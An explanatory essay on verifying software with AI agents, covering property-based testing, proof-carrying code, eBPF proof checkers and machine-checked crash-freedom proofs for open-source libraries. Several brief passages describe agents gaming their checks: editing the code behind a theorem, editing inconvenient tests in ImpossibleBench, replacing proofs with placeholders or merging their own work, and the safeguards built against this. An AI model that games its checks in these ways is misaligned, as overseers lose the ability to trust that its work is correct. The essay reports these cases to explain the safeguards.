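The loop runs the right number of times, but `islice` starts again from the beginning of the dictionary on each pass. Splitting a dictionary with entries a, b, c, d and e into chunks of two returns a and b three times and loses the other entries.

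The agent reasoned that joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary. Its test generated dictionaries of up to 100 entries and chunk sizes from 1 to 20. Hypothesis shrank the failing input to the dictionary {'0': 0, '00': 0} with a chunk size of 1. A smaller dictionary would not expose the bug, because a single entry makes a single chunk, and the first chunk is always right. The agent's patch created one iterator before the loop, so each pass continued where the last one had stopped. The maintainers acknowledged the bug and merged a fix.

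This fault appears whenever there is more than one chunk, so an ordinary unit test with two chunks would have caught it. Ordinary unit tests would also have caught two of the other four bugs that the researchers chose to report. In one, a function gave every list the same hash (a short code meant to differ between inputs), and in the other, a function left the closing bracket off every colour it produced. Part of the agent's value seems to have come from testing code that nobody had tested properly by any method.

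### What false alarms cost

The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide the cost per report by the 56% of reports that were valid and get $9.93 per valid bug. The true figure may be a little higher, because they drew their sample from the 80% of reports that a model had ranked highest. If none of the other 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12 per valid bug.

An hour of an expert's time costs several times as much as using the agent to find a valid bug. In a second round, the researchers paid three experts to check high-severity reports, which took an average of an hour per bug. The researchers dropped any report that one of the experts was unsure about, then reviewed the rest themselves. Reviewers also have to check false alarms. At the rates in the first sample, they would have to read about three reports to find one worth sending. Having a model rank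 the reports first helps a good deal. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 17 were worth sending.

Some false alarms get past careful reviewers. The agent tested a function in the Python package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter. It reasonably assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function returned a Friday for the year 2480. The researchers reported this as a bug, and the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended. The function can use the older Julian calendar, and a date that is a Sunday in that calendar may fall on a different weekday when Python treats it as a Gregorian date.

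Newer models have not removed the need for review. Naziri and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and examined 30 failures of the agent's finished tests. Only 9 were real faults. The researchers then had a model filter the failures from a larger campaign, and read every remaining candidate themselves before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers had confirmed 109, including 44 that other people had reported independently, and rejected 3.

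Testing against properties also found bugs that a fuzzer looking only for crashes would miss. Only 24 of the campaign's 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, and the rest were wrong results. Fuzzers are still useful, though. On two compilers, a specialised fuzzer found 23 crashes that the agent's tests missed, while the agent's tests found 4 others.

### Properties inferred from faulty code

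People wrote most of the code in these studies. Testing code that an agent has just produced carries a further risk, because a testing agent that infers properties from the code may mistake a bug for intended behaviour.

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, tested this on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent saw only the code. The other had to write down properties from the requirements before it opened the code, although it could add to them afterwards. Between them the two agents found 169 likely bugs. They both found 70 of these, the agent with the requirements found another 56, and the agent without them found another 43. (A model decided which failures were real bugs. People checked a sample of 25 and agreed with it each time.)

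A chat application shows the difference. Its requirements let a member with the right permission remove anyone who does not outrank them, so removing someone of equal rank is allowed. The code contained two copies of this rule, one to decide whether to show the "remove" button and one to carry out the removal. For two members of equal rank, the first copy wrongly hid the button, while the second allowed the removal. The agent that saw only the code tested whether the two copies agreed and found the conflict, but its proposed fix would have changed the correct copy to match the wrong one. The other agent tested the removal against the requirements and proposed the right fix. A test of whether the copies agreed would have passed if both had contained the same mistake.

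The requirements alone aren't enough either. In a shop application, leaving the quantity blank added one item to the cart. The agent that saw only the code found this bug because it noticed that some parts of the program checked such values and others did not. In a preliminary comparison, properties drawn only from the requirements revealed fewer bugs overall than properties drawn only from the code.

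### Properties that guide code generation

Properties can also help a model while it is still writing the program. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a Generator, which writes the code, and a Tester, which takes properties from the problem description. The Tester turns them into executable checks and discards any that contradict the example tests supplied with the problem. It then generates inputs and runs the program with the checks built in. If the program fails on several inputs, the Tester sends the Generator only the shortest one and the property that the program violated. The Generator can revise its program up to five times.

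The researchers compared PGS with simple prompting and with several methods that have a model repair its code using tests or debugging. They report that PGS repaired failed programs 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as the strongest debugging methods, though the advantage varies. On LiveCodeBench puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% at the first attempt, 72.8% with the best competing method and 75.5% with PGS. PGS therefore repaired about 34% of the initial failures, and the best competing method repaired about 26%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models leave fewer failures to repair.

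A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. The researchers took programs that had failed a test and described the same failure to the model in two ways. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, giving the model the expected and actual outputs raised the success rate from 28.1% before any repair to 32.0%, while telling it which general rule the program had broken raised the rate to 36.2%. On easy problems, the shortest failing input raised success by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

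He and colleagues argue that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so the properties a model writes need not repeat the misunderstandings in its code. On 100 problems, a model wrote correct programs 63% of the time but verified solutions correctly 87% of the time. Discarding properties that contradict the example tests raised this to 93%. However, this filter can't remove properties that are correct but too weak, because they agree with every example.

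Amazon's commercial coding tool, Kiro, uses a similar process. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how the tool extracts properties from written requirements, links each one to its requirement and generates test inputs. The tests are optional by default. When one fails, Kiro can change the program, or offer to change the requirement or the test. Changing the requirement or the test could make the failure disappear without fixing a bug in the program.

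### Inputs that the tests never reach

A property-based test can check the right property and still miss a fault that few inputs trigger. Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a storage service that passed a round-trip test 74 times and failed on the 75th input. If one input in 75 triggers such a fault, a run of 100 inputs will miss it about a quarter of the time.

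Longer runs help only if the strategy can produce the right inputs. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in Python libraries, chosen so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent had to read the documentation and work out which inputs to try. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83% of the faults. Shukla and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, and it found 88%.

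Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the misses. In 31% of them, the agent had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the fault. In another 31%, it had chosen too narrow a range of values. The Hypothesis developers saw models do the same in their own tool, putting needless limits on inputs, such as a maximum length for lists. Explicit instructions not to do this only partly solved the problem.

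The wording of the prompt also affects how many faults an agent finds. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 39% of the planted faults when asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after finding one. When asked to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, it found 81%.

### Compared with a proof

Property-based testing keeps the easiest part of a proof for people to read, the general statement of what the program should do. Shukla and colleagues have their agent keep its properties in a plain-language file, so a reviewer can compare them with the requirements without reading the code or the tests. Testing also needs no loop invariants and works on programs that nobody has tried to verify, including whole web applications.

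Tests have two advantages over proofs. A failing test provides an input that anyone can run, whereas a verifier may reject correct code. A test also checks the compiled program, and Naziri and colleagues' tests found faults in two major compilers.

Unlike a proof, testing can't guarantee that a property holds for every input. This matters most against sabotage, because the mistakes of an agent with benign goals will often affect many inputs, as the fault in `slice_dictionary` did, and tests can catch these easily. Tests are also limited to what can be observed of a program's behavior. For instance, cronie doesn't report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job, so the agent had to write 1,000 settings, cronie's limit, and then see whether one more line caused an error.

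Neither method makes up for a weak property, as the NumPy bug shows. The negative samples came from subtracting nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error. The agent proposed replacing each negative sample with zero. This would have satisfied the property and passed a verifier, but the calculation would have been as inaccurate as before. The researchers instead rewrote the formula, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

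## Proof-carrying code and the packet filters of 1996

Proof-carrying code is meant for people who run programs from producers they have no reason to trust. The producer does the hard work of finding a proof, and the recipient only has to check it. Necula and Lee introduced the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) and tried it on packet filters.

A packet filter is a small routine that looks at each packet of data arriving from the network and decides whether a particular application wants it. It has to be fast, so it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious program could overwrite anything in memory. The standard precaution in 1996 was to interpret the filter one instruction at a time, with safety checks along the way, which was slow. Necula and Lee replaced those checks with a proof:

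1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains rules for turning a program into a logical formula, the axioms a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program.
2. The producer writes the filter in machine code, uses the rules to work out its formula, proves the formula, and sends the code and proof together.
3. The kernel applies the same rules to the code it has received, and so derives the formula for itself.
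4. A small checker tests whether the proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it is, the kernel runs the filter at full speed with no further checks. If not, the kernel rejects it.

Step 3 stops a producer from attaching a valid proof of something irrelevant. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. Altered code can pass the check only if it still satisfies the policy.

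### How six instructions produce an obligation

Necula and Lee's worked example is a kernel table with one entry per user. Each entry has two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel calls the program with the tag's address in register r0. The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are safe to read, and that r0 + 8 is safe to write if the tag isn't zero.

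This program adds one to the data word when it is allowed to:

```
1   ADDQ r0, 8, r1    r1 = address of the data word
2   LDQ  r0, 8(r0)    r0 = the data word
3   LDQ  r2, -8(r1)   r2 = the tag
4   ADDQ r0, 1, r0    add one to the data
5   BEQ  r2, L1       if the tag is 0, skip to L1
6   STQ  r0, 0(r1)    write the data back
L1  RET
```

The rules start at the end and work backwards, giving the condition that must hold just before each instruction:

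- Line 6 writes to the address in r1, so r1 must be safe to write.
- Line 5 lets the program reach line 6 only if r2 isn't zero. The condition becomes "if r2 isn't zero, r1 is safe to write".
- Line 4 changes only r0, which the condition doesn't mention, so the condition stays the same.
- Line 3 reads from r1 − 8, so that address must be safe to read. The word stored there also replaces r2 in the condition.
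- Line 2 adds the requirement that r0 + 8 is safe to read.
- Line 1 sets r1 to r0 + 8, so r0 + 8 replaces r1 everywhere.

The result is the proof obligation:

```
r0 + 8 is safe to read, and
r0 + 8 - 8 is safe to read, and
if the word at r0 + 8 - 8 is not 0, r0 + 8 is safe to write
```

The producer must prove that this follows from the precondition for every value of r0 and every state of memory. Here that is easy, because r0 + 8 − 8 is just r0 and the precondition then supplies each line. (Even this simplification needs a rule of its own, since machine addition wraps around at 2^64.)

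If the producer leaves out line 5, the last line of the obligation becomes "r0 + 8 is safe to write", whatever the tag is. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so there is no valid proof and the kernel will reject the program.

### Why the producer's intentions drop out, and where they come back

The kernel would reject that program whether the producer had forgotten line 5 or removed it to attack the table. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows where a program came from but can be attached to an unsafe program as easily as to a safe one. A former doctoral student of Necula's argues in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* that the most dangerous case is a bug that a well-meaning person introduces, because the usual protections for software supply chains do little about it.

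The recipient still depends on the producer for any property the policy doesn't cover. If line 4 added 100 instead of 1, the obligation would be the same, because the condition at that point doesn't mention r0. The old proof would still be valid, and the kernel would accept a program that corrupts the user's data.

The policy for packet filters has the same limits. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, which ensures that it finishes, and it must leave certain registers alone. The policy doesn't restrict which packets the filter accepts. A filter that discards everything satisfies the policy, though that could easily be a mistake. So does a filter that accepts packets meant for somebody else, which might be spying.

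### What the proofs cost and saved

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand for the DEC Alpha processor. Their prover found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it ran without manual intervention, though at first they had to add some facts about arithmetic to it.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
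| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the checker was about five pages of C. On 200,000 packets recorded from a university network, interpreted filters were about ten times slower than the proved ones. The proved filters were also about 25% faster than the same filters with a run-time check at each memory operation.

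The kernel checks a proof only once, so the filter soon makes up the time spent checking. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, the TCP filter did so in roughly one second (1,200 packets) compared with interpretation, and in roughly half a minute (28,000 packets) compared with inserted checks.

The 25% is the better measure of what the proof contributed. Most of the tenfold gain came from running machine code instead of interpreting the filters, and a kernel can get that gain by compiling them, as Linux now does. The filters were also very small programs without loops.

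### Shrinking what the recipient must trust

The checker was small, but the recipient also had to trust the program that derived the formula. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this program had grown to 23,000 lines of C in one later system. A bug in it could make the producer prove the wrong formula and the recipient check that proof.

Appel's solution does without this program. The recipient instead describes in logic what each machine instruction does, and leaves out any step that would break the policy, such as reading a forbidden address. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next step. The producer proves this directly from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. Any rule added for convenience, like the ones that worked backwards through the six instructions, must also be proved.

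Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) reduced the trusted base to under 2,700 lines in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had 36,000, and ordinary Java systems had between 50,000 and 200,000. About 1,900 of the 2,700 lines state the theorem, and most of those describe the processor. "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," Appel and colleagues write, so these 1,900 lines are as critical as the checker.

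The smaller trusted base made more work for the producer. *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* describes foundational proofs as much harder to construct. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Princeton's history of Appel's project, says that getting all the pieces together took from 1999 to 2005, for one source language, one processor and a memory-safety policy.

### Why the method stayed rare

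Proof-carrying code made the producer responsible for proving the code safe, but it did not make the proof easier. Loops were the first obstacle. Necula and Lee also proved a 39-instruction checksum routine safe, but they had to write its loop invariant by hand, which they called the main barrier to automating proofs.

Certifying compilers, which translate a proof along with the program, were a partial answer. Morrisett (2005) explains in *Open Problems with Certifying Compilation* that they can produce proofs automatically for simple policies such as memory safety, provided the source language already guarantees them. But most of the code that needed to be trustworthy was in C or C++, which lack those guarantees. Programmers who used a safe language already had most of the benefit, and the proof mainly spared them from having to trust the compiler. Proofs of stronger policies would have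 been more valuable, but somebody would have had to write them.

Proof size was another problem. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) report in *Keel* that ExoBPF, a later attempt to bring proof-carrying code to Linux, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

### The idea returns to the kernel

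Linux now has a more general successor to the packet filter called eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel for many purposes. The kernel analyses each program itself, and sometimes rejects safe ones. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer, then writes at most 800 − u more bytes straight after them. The data always fits, but the kernel tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second write could start at byte 800 and run for 800 bytes, reaching byte 1,600, so it rejects the program.

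*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposed set of changes to Linux, would let the kernel rely on a proof when it can't establish a required condition itself. The kernel derives the condition, a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks it. With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

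Cai and colleagues then found 13 bugs in that checker. One of its rules ignored overflow, which makes 64 × 2 equal −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. They used this bug to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any condition, so an attacker could have loaded an unsafe program. They built a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds. Claude Code and Google's Gemini helped write the proofs, including about 65,000 lines connecting the C code to its specification. Keel gave the same result as the old checker on all 1,588 real program files and was 1.3 times as fast.

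*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a fuller return to the 1996 design, in which the producer supplies the loop invariants and the kernel only checks them. An early prototype handles some eBPF programs. One of the main open problems is writing a safety policy that producers and the kernel can share while eBPF keeps changing.

### Agents that supply the proof

A conventional solver finds the proofs for these kernel systems. Language models can attempt proofs that solvers can't, which has made it much cheaper for the producer to supply a proof. In *Djinnlang* (2026), people wrote only the specifications for three programs, and agents wrote the code and proofs. OpenAI's Codex finished all three in 33 minutes for an estimated $47. Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026, and much of that went to making the programs faster.

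*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) is close to Appel's version of the idea. An agent proves that a compiled smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, behaves as specified in a high-level model. The proof removes the need to trust the compiler and guarantees much more than memory safety. Agents completed several proofs from the initial prompt alone. When the source code or compiler settings changed, they repaired the existing proofs in a fraction of the original time, which is important for code that changes often. The 2026 crash-freedom proofs for open-source libraries are also about compiled code.

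Other projects attach proofs to changes in a shared code repository. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents work in parallel on a small operating system called xv6, committing code, specifications and proofs together. The proof assistant Rocq then checks one theorem about the whole system, and the check fails if the specifications of the system's parts conflict.

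*TLA-Verus* (2026) allows a merge only if both the mechanical checks and a reviewer accept the change. An agent with administrator rights could merge its own work, so *TLA-Verus* isolates the agents and puts the decision in a program they can't alter. *ProofPatch* (2026) rechecks the Lean proofs in a pull request and records which theorem statements a person has reviewed. If a change replaces a proof with a placeholder, the tool blocks the merge, but the person's review still counts because the theorem statement is the same.

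In most of these projects, the proof stays with the team that produced the code. The essay on *The Matrix* describes a more ambitious idea, a market where agents sell each other code with proofs, even to competitors who distrust them. Some proposals use the term "proof-carrying" more loosely. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines and the correctness checks are only "inspired by" proof-carrying code.

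As proofs become easier to produce, broader policies become practical, but somebody still has to think of what to put in them. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software together with proofs. A faulty routine for deriving encryption keys passed every proof obligation because nobody had specified the property it broke.

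## Crash-freedom proofs for code in 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which programmers had already written for another purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries were existing projects, and Claude wrote only the proofs and some patches, so this is mainly a test of what agents can prove about other people's code.

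### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzzer needs a small program, called a harness, to pass its partly random bytes to the library. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs harnesses of this kind for many open-source libraries. A harness for the maximum function, written in C, might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  int xs[100];
  size_t n = size / 4;
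  if (n == 0 || n > 100) return 0;
  memcpy(xs, data, 4 * n);
  maximum(xs, n);
  return 0;
}
```

The harness turns bytes from the fuzzer into a list of 1 to 100 whole numbers, calls the function and ignores the result. The fuzzer runs the harness repeatedly with different bytes and reports any crash.

Anthropic and Theorem kept the harnesses but replaced the repeated runs with a proof. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process, which they call OSS-Verify:

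1. The library and its harness are compiled into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. A tool combines this program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and of how Linux runs a process, and generates a theorem. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof of the theorem in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

In plain words, the theorem is:

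```
For every input shorter than 64 MB,
every response the modelled Linux can give,
and every memory layout,
the compiled program exits normally.
```

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try a meaningful share of them.

A C program that reads past the end of a buffer often gets whatever bytes are there and continues. OSS-Fuzz therefore compiles C code with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which add checks that stop the program when it makes an invalid memory access or does something else the language leaves undefined. Anthropic and Theorem did the same, so a proof that the program always "exits normally" also rules out many errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

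The harness still determines what the theorem covers. The harness above returns immediately if the input is 404 bytes or longer, so the theorem would be true of every input up to 64 MB but wouldn't show whether `maximum` is safe on a list of 101 numbers. The theorem would also hold for the faulty version that starts its running maximum at 0, because returning a wrong number isn't a crash.

A programmer can change that by adding assertions, which are checks that stop the program if a condition is false. If the harness asserted the two clauses of the postcondition after calling `maximum`, a wrong answer would count as a crash. Proving the same theorem would then show that `maximum` returns the right answer for every list of up to 100 numbers. Lim and colleagues note that many real harnesses contain such checks, such as compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.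 For those libraries, the proof also shows that decompression recovers the original data.

### What happens when the proof fails

Suppose a parser needs 100 bytes of memory for each item in its input and calculates the total as an unsigned 32-bit number. An input of 43 million one-byte items needs 4.3 billion bytes, but a 32-bit number wraps around to zero at about 4.295 billion. The parser therefore reserves only about 5 MB and then writes far past the end of that memory.

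A fuzzer is unlikely to find this fault, because fuzzers mostly try small inputs, which run faster. Trying to prove the code safe would expose it. To show that each write stays inside the reserved memory, Claude would have to show that the multiplication never wraps around. That is false for some inputs under 64 MB, so the proof cannot be completed, and the user can find the faulty line from the step that fails. Lim and colleagues report that the project found bugs that only inputs of tens of megabytes can trigger.

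When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one instead.

Claude can edit the code that defines the theorem, so it could make any theorem provable by deleting the code that makes it hard. A program that exits immediately, for example, never crashes. The project discourages this by penalising patches, giving extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logging every patch for an audit. The extra credit is a clever use of the method, because a proof that a patch changes the program's behaviour only on inputs that used to crash would rule out most ways of removing the program's useful behaviour. The penalties and the audit are still needed because the theorem alone doesn't require the library to do anything useful. Letting agents edit what they are checked against also led them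 to edit inconvenient tests in *ImpossibleBench*.

### The size of the proofs and the bugs they found

The project covered 239 entry points, each with its own harness, in the 123 libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET gives the size of the proofs in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours every day would need 17 years to get through them. (Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines, without explaining what that number includes.)

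That is about 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction. The best-known earlier project of this kind is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that experts verified by hand. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that seL4 had more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. The two ratios use different units, but if a line of C becomes five instructions, Claude's proofs are roughly eight times as long as seL4's for the same amount of source code, even though the seL4 proof establishes much more than freedom from crashes. Part of the difference comes from working on machine code, where a proof has to follow every register and memory address. Some of it may be repetition, since Lim and colleagues note that the method does not yet reuse proofs of shared components.

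The proofs' length would matter a great deal if people had to write or read them. Lim and colleagues report that seL4 took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify. Anthropic said its project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Langley points out that once a theorem is stated correctly, only the existence of its proof matters.

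Langley cautions that very complicated proofs can make a checker run out of memory, and that proofs have to be repaired when the code changes, which is why the seL4 team put a lot of effort into structuring theirs. Langley thinks enough automation may mostly solve the repair problem. For software that agents write, repair matters more than memory because agents change the code so often. Proofs about machine code are especially likely to need repair, since a new compiler version can change the instructions even if the source stays the same. Lim and colleagues also list the token cost of the proofs among the things that must come down before verification can be as routine as fuzzing.

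Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process. One, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML parser libexpat, is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132. OpenNET reports that some of the others were logic errors.

These libraries had been in OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already had a chance to find the easy crashes. The remaining bugs were presumably honest mistakes, so finding them is good evidence that proof can be useful when nobody is trying to cause harm. It is weaker evidence that the proof itself was needed, because Claude had to study each program closely to attempt one, and an agent that studied it equally closely just to look for bugs might have found many of the same ones. Only a proof, however, can show that no such bug remains within the limits of the theorem.

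Claude could not prove every target. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. It is also publishing trusted components that had not been public before and has invited others to check the work. Anyone who wants to use the method on a particular library would need the number of failures, as well as the 239 successes, to estimate how likely it is to work.

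### A proof about one way of using the library

The most serious criticism of the project concerns the harnesses. Lim and colleagues, whose group at the National University of Singapore has worked on fuzzing for a decade, argue that a typical harness makes one fixed sequence of calls because it was written to feed random bytes to a library efficiently. A proof about such a harness covers only that sequence.

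They illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of data in pieces. A client opens the stream, asks for some number of bytes as often as it likes, and closes it. The library should never copy more bytes than are left. By mistake, it limits each request to the total length of the stream instead. Here is what happens when a client reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream:

| | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied |
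|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

The second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The limit is correct on the first read, when the total length equals the number of bytes left. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so it never crashes on any input, and Claude could prove this. The library would be "verified", but an ordinary client could still make it read memory it shouldn't.

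Lim and colleagues invented this library, so the example shows that such a gap can exist but not how often it occurs in the 123 real ones. Some real harnesses make many different calls, and a library may have several harnesses. But programs commonly read files in pieces, so the example is hard to dismiss.

A harness that makes calls in random order needs a precondition that describes which sequences of calls are legal. Without one, the crash-freedom theorem would be false even for a library with no bugs, because some sequences misuse the library. For example, a client that reads from a stream after closing it may crash, and no C library guarantees otherwise.

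Lim and colleagues call a harness with such a precondition a verification harness. It treats its input as a list of instructions. For the stream library, a simple version could read one byte of input at a time and act on it as follows:

- 0 opens the stream, if it is closed
- 1 closes the stream, if it is open
- any other number k reads k bytes, if the stream is open

The harness skips any instruction whose condition isn't met. The input 0, 40, 40 opens the stream and reads from it twice, which exposes the bug. A proof for all inputs would cover every legal sequence of calls up to the length limit, with reads of nearly every size up to 255 bytes.

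Lim and colleagues use agents to find out which sequences of calls are legal in a real library. One agent extracts the rules from the code and documentation. A second writes the harness and improves it by measuring how much of the library it reaches. A third writes the rules about the order of calls in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after a close, there is no read until the next open". A last step ensures that each condition in the harness corresponds to one of the rules. The researchers have published harnesses for 29 libraries, which they checked by hand.

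They offer these harnesses as open challenges because proving them is harder. The prover has to reason about sequences of any length and about data that the library keeps between calls. It isn't yet clear how many of the harnesses current agents can prove.

The work of writing a specification therefore shifts to the precondition. The postcondition "it does not crash" takes no effort to write and applies to any program, but writing the precondition requires knowing how callers are allowed to use the library. A fuzz harness avoids this work by being very narrow, like a specification of the maximum function that allows only lists with one element. A narrow precondition also makes an agent's proof easier, so people need to check preconditions as carefully as any other specification.

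### The modelled computer and a proof for x86

The theorem also depends on the model of the computer. According to EconoTimes and OpenNET, its main limits are that each program has a single thread and a fixed memory budget, that it includes all the code it needs instead of loading shared libraries when it starts, and that the proofs don't cover faulty hardware. The theorem therefore doesn't cover crashes that happen only when two threads change the same data at once, or bugs that need more than 64 MB of input, such as the Java midpoint fault, which appears only in arrays of more than about a billion elements. The 64 MB limit can be raised by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

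Verifying compiled code removes the compiler and the supporting code built into the program from the trusted base. The proof is about the compiled instructions, so a bug in the compiler or supporting code that made the program crash would make the theorem false. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a bug in supporting code, a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which somebody found by fuzzing a compression library that had been verified at the source level.

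Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not on RISC-V. A different compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the proofs don't carry over directly. A second project has begun to address x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program of this kind.

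| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
| Standard C library | musl | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Program type | Single-threaded, self-contained | Single-threaded, self-contained |
| Extent | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | A research preview with proofs about a few programs |

The difference in extent is partly due to how complicated x86 programs are. Before a C program's own code runs, the standard library runs setup code, which typically involves about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. The setup code calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The glibc version selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it uses special instructions to compare many characters at once.

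Zellic's proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, and shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during glibc's setup, but restricts what it may do before crashing. It also assumes one particular processor model, a kernel that always grants memory requests, and no outside interference. These are sizeable assumptions, but the project had only started in mid-September, about six weeks before the announcement.

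People disagree about how much to trust proofs like these. Leip argues that the parts that must still be trusted are manageable, because the checker and the processor model need careful review only once, however many programs people verify with them, and the statement about each program is much shorter than its proof. Keles thinks the trusted part is still huge, because it includes descriptions of the processor and Linux, and a mistake in either could invalidate every proof that relies on it. Keles adds that a proof's claim about all inputs is harder for a person to check than a failing test.

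Keles also points out that when verifying a program took years, readers could assume that researchers had not devoted them to a trivial property. That assumption no longer holds, because agents have made proofs much easier to produce. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. By that standard, "123 verified libraries" is a poor description of Anthropic and Theorem's result, which is that 239 specific programs, each using part of a library in a particular way, do not crash on inputs under 64 MB in a model of RISC-V and Linux.

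The project took its fuzz harnesses from libraries that were already using them to look for bugs, so nobody had designed them to be easy to prove. This reduces the risk that the properties are trivial. Theorem's *lf-lean* also derives specifications from existing material, namely the source code of the programs to be translated.

### Proofs that the answers are right

A proof that a program never crashes would miss many logic bugs, a large class of faults in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave. The proof would catch such a bug only if the harness happened to contain an assertion about the rule in question. Logic bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

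The project with Theorem also included proofs of correct behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common data compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the public 1996 document that defines the format. As with the libraries, the code being checked already existed.

The format's error checks show what such a proof adds. Compressed data in this format starts with two bytes that, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. For example, many files start with the bytes 120 and 156, and 120 × 256 + 156 is 30,876, or 31 × 996. The compressed data ends with a checksum of the original data. RFC 1950 requires a decompressor to check both and report an error if either is wrong. Skipping the checksum would not make a decompressor crash, so the crash-freedom theorem would still hold. But the decompressor would return damaged data without warning,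 which would violate the other theorem.

Zlib is a favourable case because engineers had agreed on an exact description of the format decades earlier, and most software has no such description. The document is in English, though, so somebody has to translate it into logic before anyone can prove anything about it. If the translation misses a rule, the proof won't cover that rule.

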